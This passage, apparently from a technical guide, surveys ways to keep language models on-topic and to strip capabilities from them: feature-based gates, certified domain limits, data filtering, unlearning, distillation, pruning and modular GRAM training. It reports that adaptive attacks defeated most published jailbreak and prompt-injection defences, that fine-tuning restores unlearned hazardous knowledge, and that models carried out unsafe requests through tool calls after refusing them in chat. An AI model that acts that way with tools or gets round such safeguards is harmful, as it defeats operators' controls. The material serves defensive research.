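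Most gates learn from examples of both in-scope and off-topic requests, but nobody can collect examples of everything off-topic. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) trained a gate on in-scope text alone in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, much as Hernandez's passive scoping specifies only what to keep. The gate uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features match recognisable concepts, such as company earnings or software updates.

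1. The researchers run in-scope texts through the model and translate the activations at each layer into features.
2. They average the features over each text, discard those that are common in all kinds of writing, and keep the ten strongest at each layer.
3. They count how often each feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next. These counts describe how the model usually processes in-scope text.
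4. For a new request, they calculate how unusual its transitions between layers are. If the score is too high, the gate rejects the request.

They tested the gate on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They compared it with a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after the model gets extra training on in-scope material. The table gives the share of in-scope texts that each gate would wrongly reject when its threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts.

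| In-scope and out-of-scope texts | Feature gate, 2B | Feature gate, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts against film reviews | 62% | 34% | 1% |
| One news category against three others | 3–51% | 31–59% | 67–80% |
| Some voice-assistant commands against others | 15% | 32% | 15% |
| 150 narrow customer intents against everything else | 83% | 48% | 56% |

A gate that turns away 15% of honest customers would reject about 750 of the shop's 5,000 daily messages. The feature gate isn't ready to be used alone, though it did better than the likelihood ratio at separating news categories. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute its failure on the 150 intents to features that are too coarse to tell so many narrow requests apart. Some mistakes also reflect real overlap between topics, as when a gate trained on business news accepted technology articles about a chip company's profits.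 An operator can trace such a decision to named features, which is an advantage over a plain score.

### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

All of these methods are supported only by test results, and none is guaranteed to withstand attacks that nobody has tried. Emde and colleagues propose a guarantee called *domain certification*, which sets an upper limit on the probability of an off-topic answer, whatever the user types.

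The method, VALID, uses a second language model, the guide, trained only on in-scope text. The guide never receives the user's message, so a jailbreak can't act on it directly. When the main model proposes an answer, the program compares how likely the main model was to write it given the message with how likely the guide was to write it given no message. If the first probability is too many times larger than the second, the answer is probably off-topic and the program discards it. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

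Write L(y|x) for the main model's probability of giving answer y to message x, G(y) for the guide's probability of y, and N for the number of tokens in y. The program accepts y only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a strictness setting that the operator chooses. On any one attempt, the system can output y only if it passes this test, so the chance of its doing so is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With up to T attempts, the whole system's probability M(y|x) of giving that answer satisfies

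M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The user's message x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of message can raise the limit.

For example, suppose an answer has 20 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1. If the answer is a Python script and the guide for a medical chatbot gives each token an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand), the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. If it is a medical answer and the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻⁴, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2²⁰. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this limit doesn't restrict the medical answer, as intended.

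Emde and colleagues built such a medical system from Llama-3-8B and a guide with 184 million weights, and used general-knowledge questions as the forbidden material. With the limit set at one in 100,000 for every forbidden answer in the test set, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. The main model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark, but 66.7% when only accepted answers counted. Tightening the limit to one in ten billion lowered the score to 47.7%.

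The guarantee only limits the chance of each exact answer separately. A Python script can be written in a huge number of ways, and the chance of getting some version of it is the sum of the chances of all of them. If a million versions each have a limit of one in 100,000, the limits add up to 10, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum or list every forbidden answer, so they certify the system against a finite set of examples.

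The guide scores answers without the question, which also causes mistakes. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax chatbot to someone who asks when a report is due, but it would score just as well as an answer to how often to shower. The method can't detect wrong or harmful answers on the permitted topic either, because the guide is a weak model that can do little more than recognise medical text. An attacker might try to get the main model to include text that the guide rates as likely, though Emde and colleagues think this would rarely produce coherent forbidden content.

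### What happens when attackers adapt

The most sobering evidence on refusals comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used a language model to propose and improve prompts, others used reinforcement learning or gradients, and people attacked some of the defences by hand.

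| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
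| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every case.

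These results concern dangerous requests and hijacked agents, so they don't measure how likely a shop's customer is to get free Python code. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a lot of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters could see the filter's confidence score, which a shop would hide. Few people would go to such trouble for code they can get cheaply elsewhere. But the shop's gate and fine-tuned refusals use the same techniques as the defences that failed, and there is no obvious reason they would be stronger. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

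Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism and changed how they test. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) says that safety claims are not credible without adaptive evaluation. It also cites a separate attack, which made three changes to the attack in the original evaluation and broke both released circuit-breaker models every time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests combinations of defences and reports results only from attackers who know the defence they face.

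Some newer defences do better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a detector that tracks how a request's activations change inside the model. In adaptive tests, at most 19% of jailbreaks both worked and escaped detection, compared with an average of 74% for earlier detectors. However, those tests used a gradient-based attack on Llama 2, an old model. Nasr and colleagues had found gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommended other kinds, so a stronger attack could well succeed more often.

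Combining defences might help, but nobody has found a combination that works best everywhere. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found no single best defence. It tests combinations that act at different stages, such as before and after the model answers, and measures attack success, memory use and the usefulness of the answers. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters didn't stop their attacks.

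### Why the capability is still there

A model that refuses to write Python can usually still write it. Fine-tuning on refusals rewards the model for refusing certain kinds of request, but does not penalise it for keeping the ability to write the program.

Operators often train refusals in a way that leaves the original model fully intact. Yunis and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Removing the added weights restores the original model. They also compared activations before and after training, and found that fine-tuning and DPO changed them only near the end of the text the model was reading. They suggest that this leaves "cracks" for attackers. Circuit breakers changed activations across the whole text, which may be why they resisted simple jailbreaks better. But the adaptive attacks that beat circuit breakers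 every time got the harmful answers from the model itself, so the model must still have contained the knowledge.

A model may also refuse a request in chat but carry it out when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, comparing their replies in chat with their actions when they could call tools. The models often made tool calls for unsafe requests they had refused in chat, in the worst case for 66% of them. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weak signal does not fully explain them. A shop that tests its chatbot's refusals only in conversation could therefore overestimate the chatbot's safety once it has tools.

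Classifier gates and steering don't change the model's weights, so they are easy to adjust. A provider can also turn off a gate for selected customers, as Anthropic does with its cyber classifiers. Customers who can reach a model only through the shop's app can't remove the gate and have to find a way past it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the gate or train it to stop refusing.

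## Removing knowledge and skills from a model

Refusal training usually leaves the underlying ability in place. A developer who wants a model without it can try keeping the relevant text out of the training data, training the ability out of a finished model, cutting parts out of the network, or making a separate model that learns only what its task requires.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | What comes out | Main cost |
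|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training text and a filter for the unwanted topic | The text, before training starts | A full-size model that has seen little on the topic | Training from scratch; the filter itself is cheap |
| Unlearning | A finished model, examples to forget and examples to keep | The weights, in a short extra round of training | The same model, now bad at the forgotten topic | Little computing, but some damage to related knowledge |
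| Pruning | A finished model and examples of the wanted task | The network, which loses neurons or other parts, and then the remaining weights | A smaller model | Some retraining and some loss of skill at the wanted task |
| Distillation, or a small specialised model | A large model to imitate, or text on the wanted task | The weights of a second network | A separate model | Anything up to the cost of full training |

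A shop that rents its model can't use any of these methods, and can only choose a smaller or more specialised model from those on offer. A shop that runs an open model has the weights, so it could try the last three methods.

### Leaving text out of the training data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Data filtering removes documents on an unwanted topic before this stage starts. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that ran the best-known test of filtering, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

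In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tried to exclude from the training data biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tested the models for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for it.

Their filter has two stages.

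1. A program searches every document for technical terms that a language model extracted from relevant biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, which clears about 92% of the collection at almost no cost.
2. A small classifier scores the remaining documents and discards those that look hazardous.

Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

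| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either test of hazardous knowledge. Both filtered models scored about that on the cloze version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. They scored higher on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because some knowledge remained or because they could spot likely answers. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio.

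Filtering hardly changed general scores. However, the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge of hazardous biology and was much weaker than other open models of its size. A much stronger model might infer more of the missing material from what remains.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology papers. This took about 10,000 training steps and 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtering held up throughout, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

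O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They think good data may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

Filtering did much less when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from doing well with the summary, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt. A filtered chatbot with a web search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned, although a user who can search the web gains less from having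 a chatbot do it.

The researchers also tried training on false biology because they thought a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised scores for hazardous knowledge.

### Finer filters and their side effects

Developers have begun to filter their models' training data, but publish little about it. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions removing hazardous biosecurity text. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could afford this work but are "incredibly secretive" about how they train.

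In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second stage, so a good classifier score doesn't guarantee a good filter. They left the question of whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge for later work.

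Filtering whole documents wastes text, because a long article may contain only one sentence on the unwanted topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a closely related field. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In the more effective version, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

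Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much computing an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, it needed about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 of that used to train the document-filtered model. Both gaps grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and showed no measurable loss on other subjects.

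A model without medical knowledge should still refuse health questions rather than make up answers. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would be a serious problem for a shop using it.

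Filtering may also work outside language. *Protein language models* learn from amino acid sequences, and a developer might want one that handles human proteins but not viral ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering made a model with 650 million weights worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap kept growing over 150,000 training steps. Predictions for other proteins barely changed. But the study covers a single model family, ESM-2, which is already relatively poor at viral proteins.

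Filtering training data helps little if a model learns the unwanted skill and the wanted ones from the same text. Anthropic is developing removable modules as an alternative, but warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to work.

### Unlearning, and why it often only suppresses

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to remove chosen knowledge or skills. The developer needs a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted material, and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe one of the simplest methods, gradient difference, which adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

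L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ).

Each term on the right is a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text in that set. Because the forget term has a minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The retain term keeps the model good at everything else. Other methods replace the forget term. MaxEnt pushes the model towards treating all next tokens as equally likely, while RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations on forget examples in a random direction.

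Both terms in gradient difference depend only on the model's outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a toy example with two weights, a and b. The model's output for an input x is

a × b × x,

where x is either 1 or −1. Suppose the skill to remove is repeating the input, which the model does when a = b = 1. Setting a to 0 makes every output zero, and so does setting both weights to 0. An unlearning objective that asks only for zero outputs is equally satisfied by either. But if b is still 1, a single step of ordinary training can return a to 1 and restore the skill completely. If both weights are 0, ordinary training gets stuck, because a small change to either weight alone has no effect on the output.

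Lee and colleagues showed the same thing in real networks. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second "oracle" model on English alone. Ideally, unlearning Korean would make the bilingual model behave exactly like the oracle. They therefore trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

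They then fine-tuned both on Korean. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, although their outputs had matched before this fine-tuning. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The difference must therefore have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights. An experiment with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills gave the same pattern.

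Published unlearning methods have usually been easy to reverse. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%. Deeb and Roger unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others. Recovery of facts that were not in the fine-tuning data is good evidence that the model still held them.

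Methods from 2026 do better, though most of the evidence comes from short attacks.

- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight model on WMDP-Bio. After unlearning with NPO, a common method, the model answered 26% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on 60 samples raised this to 63%. With the paper's added protection, the same attack reached only 36%.
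- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) removed a tenth of a dataset from a model, then retrained the model on a tenth of what it had removed. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the removed data. This is a test of forgetting particular texts, which may be easier than forgetting a skill.
- *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced a method called K-FADE and attacked it along with two earlier ones, using 200 steps of fine-tuning. K-FADE held up best when the training text was unrelated, but none of the methods resisted training on related documents.

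These attacks can show that a method is weak, but they use far less training than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, so withstanding them does not show that a method is as durable as filtering.

### How much longer a filtered model holds out

Direct comparisons favour filtering, but the margin depends heavily on how the researchers measure it. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

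Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked in *DETER* whether developers could do better by unlearning during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them for a reversed training step after every 50 ordinary steps, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text, like the forget term in gradient difference. The table shows how many tokens of training on medical papers it then took to match the unfiltered model's predictions.

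| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, DETER required 20 times as much text as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. DETER did some further damage to biology, though less than RMU or token filtering did at the larger size. On medical exam questions, its lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

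The filtering figures are also thousands of times smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also larger. A claim that a model "resists" some amount of fine-tuning means little unless it specifies the test used to define recovery.

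The most serious challenge comes from Rosati and colleagues, who tested the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. Different sets of weights can give a model identical answers but make it learn at different speeds in further training. An attacker can convert one set into another with little compute and no extra data. In a short attack of 293 training updates on WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% on held-out questions and the filtered one 45.3%. When the filtered model was first converted to learn faster, it reached 54.0%. Converting the unfiltered model to learn more slowly held it to 42.7%, so it looked more resistant than the unconverted filtered model.

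Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore add little or no resistance of its own, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. An attacker would use whichever version learns fastest, so the fair comparison is 54.0% for the filtered model against at least 60.0% for the unfiltered one. That gap is much smaller than the original gap, and it is uncertain with only three runs of each, but it isn't zero. The attack was also far shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues are right, more generally, that the absence of information from a model doesn't guarantee slow recovery, and that a test of recovery has to allow for such conversions. They accept that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

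### Copying the wanted skills into a new network

In *distillation*, a "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The oracle experiment suggests that it also has a security benefit, because a student that starts from random weights has no leftover knowledge to recover.

Lee and colleagues tested this by removing skills from teacher models through unlearning, then distilling the teachers into students. In the arithmetic experiment, the best teacher scored 80% on addition and subtraction after unlearning, and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Students distilled from such teachers relearned the removed skills much more slowly than the teachers did. A worse teacher, which scored 62% and 6.8%, produced a student that was less resistant to relearning.

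Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + α × β × (random noise),

then distils until the student has recovered the wanted skills. At α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and at α = 1 nothing of the original remains. A larger α makes the removed skill harder to restore but requires more training. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

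Those results come from small models with artificially separate skills. On Google's Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed recovery but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data and expects a developer with more resources to do better.

### Pruning and small specialised models

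Pruning deletes neurons or other parts of a model that seem unimportant for the wanted task, and more training usually follows to repair the damage. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that skills often share neurons, which makes it hard for pruning to remove only the unwanted ones. They trained small networks on two artificial skills, then cut as many neurons as they could while keeping the first skill recoverable to 98% accuracy. A little training often restored part of the second skill. Extra training with a penalty that concentrates the first skill in fewer neurons solved the problem in these toy networks.

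Researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python. Pruning and retraining took less data than distilling a new model of the same size or training one from scratch. But after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest importance scores for Python. The scoring method therefore didn't identify a separate set of Python neurons, if the model has one.

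Training a narrow model from the start avoids the problem, but the model may fail to learn a complex task if it isn't also trained on simpler ones. In a further experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a network had to learn a complex task made up of simpler tasks. 27 of 40 networks learned it when the training data included examples of the simpler tasks, but none of 40 did when the data contained only complex examples. The task is contrived, and companies do train some good narrow systems, such as those in self-driving cars, without a broad collection of text. Still, a shop's chatbot may need a lot of training on general language to handle a customer's rambling complaint.

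*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) gives figures for full-size language models. The table shows a Llama model's average scores before and after pruning with Cus-Prun, the paper's method.

| Tests | Before pruning | After pruning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of specialist tests | 46.7 | 38.9 | 83% |
| Second group | 59.8 | 53.2 | 89% |
| Third group | 57.0 | 52.2 | 92% |
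| General capability | 64.1 | 51.4 | 80% |

The method is designed to make models cheaper without losing general ability, and it did this better than three older pruning methods, which cut the general score to between 17.7 and 22.3. As a security measure, it removes very little, because the pruned model kept four-fifths of its general score. The model also got worse at the jobs it was meant to keep.

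### Whether a narrower model is safer or only knows less

Removing a skill from a chatbot reduces what an attacker gains by taking control of it, but doesn't necessarily make taking control harder. Michaud and colleagues write that narrow systems "may" pose fewer safety risks, but they didn't attack their Python models or measure what those models could do outside Python. The Cus-Prun scores come from ordinary benchmarks, which don't test resistance to attack.

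O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models through the prompt, using sets of worked examples and automatically optimised strings. Both attacks extracted less information about hazardous biology from the filtered models than from the unfiltered one, though circuit breakers protected better than filtering against the worked examples. This shows that removing knowledge from a model reduces what jailbreaks can extract. None of these studies tested whether a filtered, pruned or distilled model is less likely to follow a prompt injection, which is the more pressing danger for the shop's email-reading agent.

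Filtering a model's training data may not make the model harder to attack through the prompt. Two teams that O'Brien and colleagues cite filtered out toxic text rather than technical knowledge, and their models were sometimes easier to attack this way than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. Following an injected instruction looks more like a tendency than a fact. Choosing a smaller model may even increase the risk if it follows its system prompt less reliably, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with plain off-topic questions in Lei and colleagues' tests.

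### When recovery by fine-tuning matters

*Recovery by fine-tuning* means restoring a removed capability by training the model further on a small amount of relevant data. A test of removal should include it because two models that give the same answers to ordinary questions can differ greatly in how quickly a skill returns. The test should compare the model with one that never had the skill, since any model can learn from enough examples. A good test also tries several training settings and reports the one that works best for the attacker, as Lee and colleagues did.

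The test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer can't recall the copies. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* and several of the other studies report that even harmless training can reverse unlearning, so a shop that fine-tunes an open model on its old support conversations might do this by accident. The shop should repeat its tests after any such update.

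A provider that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights is in a better position. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that the provider can reapply the unlearning update with little compute after each customer's training job, before the customer uses the model. The provider could also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing.

Weak unlearning may still be worth having in a closed model, because customers who can only send it messages can't retrain it. Adaptive jailbreaks and prompts that supply the missing information are more relevant tests of such a model than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is still informative in the lab, because a skill that returns after ten examples was never removed, and a clever enough prompt might also bring it out.

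## Capabilities that can be switched on and off

Filtering a model's training data produces a model with a fixed set of capabilities. A provider might want to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with knowledge of advanced virology and give a shop one without it. With filtering, this takes two training runs, and each further combination of capabilities takes another. Training even one of the largest models is very expensive, so several research groups are trying to build a single model whose capabilities the provider can switch on for some deployments and off for others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls each set of switched-on capabilities a capability profile.

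### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, a program runs text through the network and measures how badly the network predicted it. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Every text can change almost every weight, so knowledge of a subject such as virology ends up spread through the network.

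*Gradient routing* controls which weights store that knowledge. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients by a mask before updating the weights. A mask value of 1 lets a change through and 0 blocks it. The mask depends on the text, so a developer can let virology papers change only a chosen group of weights while still using the whole network to predict the papers' text. Cloud and colleagues remove a topic in three steps.

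1. They add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. On selected words in texts about the unwanted topic, they reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. They delete the extra neurons and briefly train the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

One test compared gradient routing with filtering on a model with 28 million weights that wrote children's stories. The unwanted topic was forests and trees. When every story on that topic was labelled, filtering withstood retraining better than gradient routing. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

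Gradient routing still works when some labels are missing because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a group of neurons has become useful for predicting a topic, it also helps to predict unlabelled text on that topic. This reduces the prediction errors on that text, so the other weights learn less from it. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely associated with that position also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

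However, the method could do a lot of damage to general ability. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology and then deleted the neurons that had learned from them. The deletion initially raised the model's loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous examples, the remaining increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on hazardous text.

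*Selective gradient masking*, the immediate predecessor of GRAM, is gentler. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some weights for the unwanted topic and train only those weights on text labelled with that topic. They switch the reserved weights off while training on some of the other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology.

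After deleting the reserved weights, the researchers fine-tuned the model to see how quickly it relearned biology. It took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 50 for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. A strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, but its filter had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, which selective masking did not discard. Selective masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

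Very little of the unwanted topic leaked into the other weights. In a test on a small English and Spanish model, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights.

### How GRAM works

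GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends the idea to several capabilities in one model. AE Studio, a software and research company, developed it with Anthropic, and Roland and colleagues published a summary on 8 July 2026.

1. Before training, the developer chooses the sensitive categories and adds a small group of neurons for each one to every layer. Each group is a module, and the rest of the network is the core.
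2. When the model trains on general text, the core learns as usual. Some of the time, the program also switches on a random module, so the core learns to work well whether modules are on or off.
3. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict it together. The virology module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. The other modules stay off.
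4. When the model is in use, the provider keeps the modules that a deployment needs and switches off or deletes the others.

At each layer, the outputs of the core and the modules simply add up:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x),

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 for "on" or 0 for "off". Intermediate values also work. When Roland and colleagues raised one m gradually from 0 to 1, the capability returned gradually and general performance stayed the same.

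Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version of the third step, in which only the module learns from sensitive text. In the main experiment, the core also learned from about half of the sensitive batches. The developer has to choose this share, because a core that learns from more sensitive text works better with the modules but keeps more sensitive knowledge after they are removed.

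### Measuring what is left with the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each capability with a *compute ratio*. They first train a baseline model on all the data and record how its loss on each kind of text falls over time. They then find the point in the baseline's training at which it predicted that text as well as the model under test. If L(s) is the baseline's loss after s training steps, then

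compute ratio = L⁻¹(tested model's loss) ÷ L⁻¹(baseline's final loss),

where L⁻¹ converts a loss back into a number of steps. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, its ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 matches the finished baseline, and a better model scores above 1.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which any model can learn elsewhere, so even a model that has never seen such a paper scores well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's virology knowledge remains. It is more useful to compare the ratio with that of a filtered model, which shows how low the ratio goes when the topic was never in the training data.

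### Three experiments with GRAM

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave each of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, its own module in a model with 26 million weights. They compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, with MaxEnt unlearning and with LoRA. For the LoRA version, they trained a core model without the four topics, then added a separate set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, for each topic.

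They also imitated an attacker by fine-tuning each model on a small sample of the removed topic.

| Compute ratio on stories | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. MaxEnt initially removed the least capability, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed. LoRA removed the most, but its core was also noticeably weaker.

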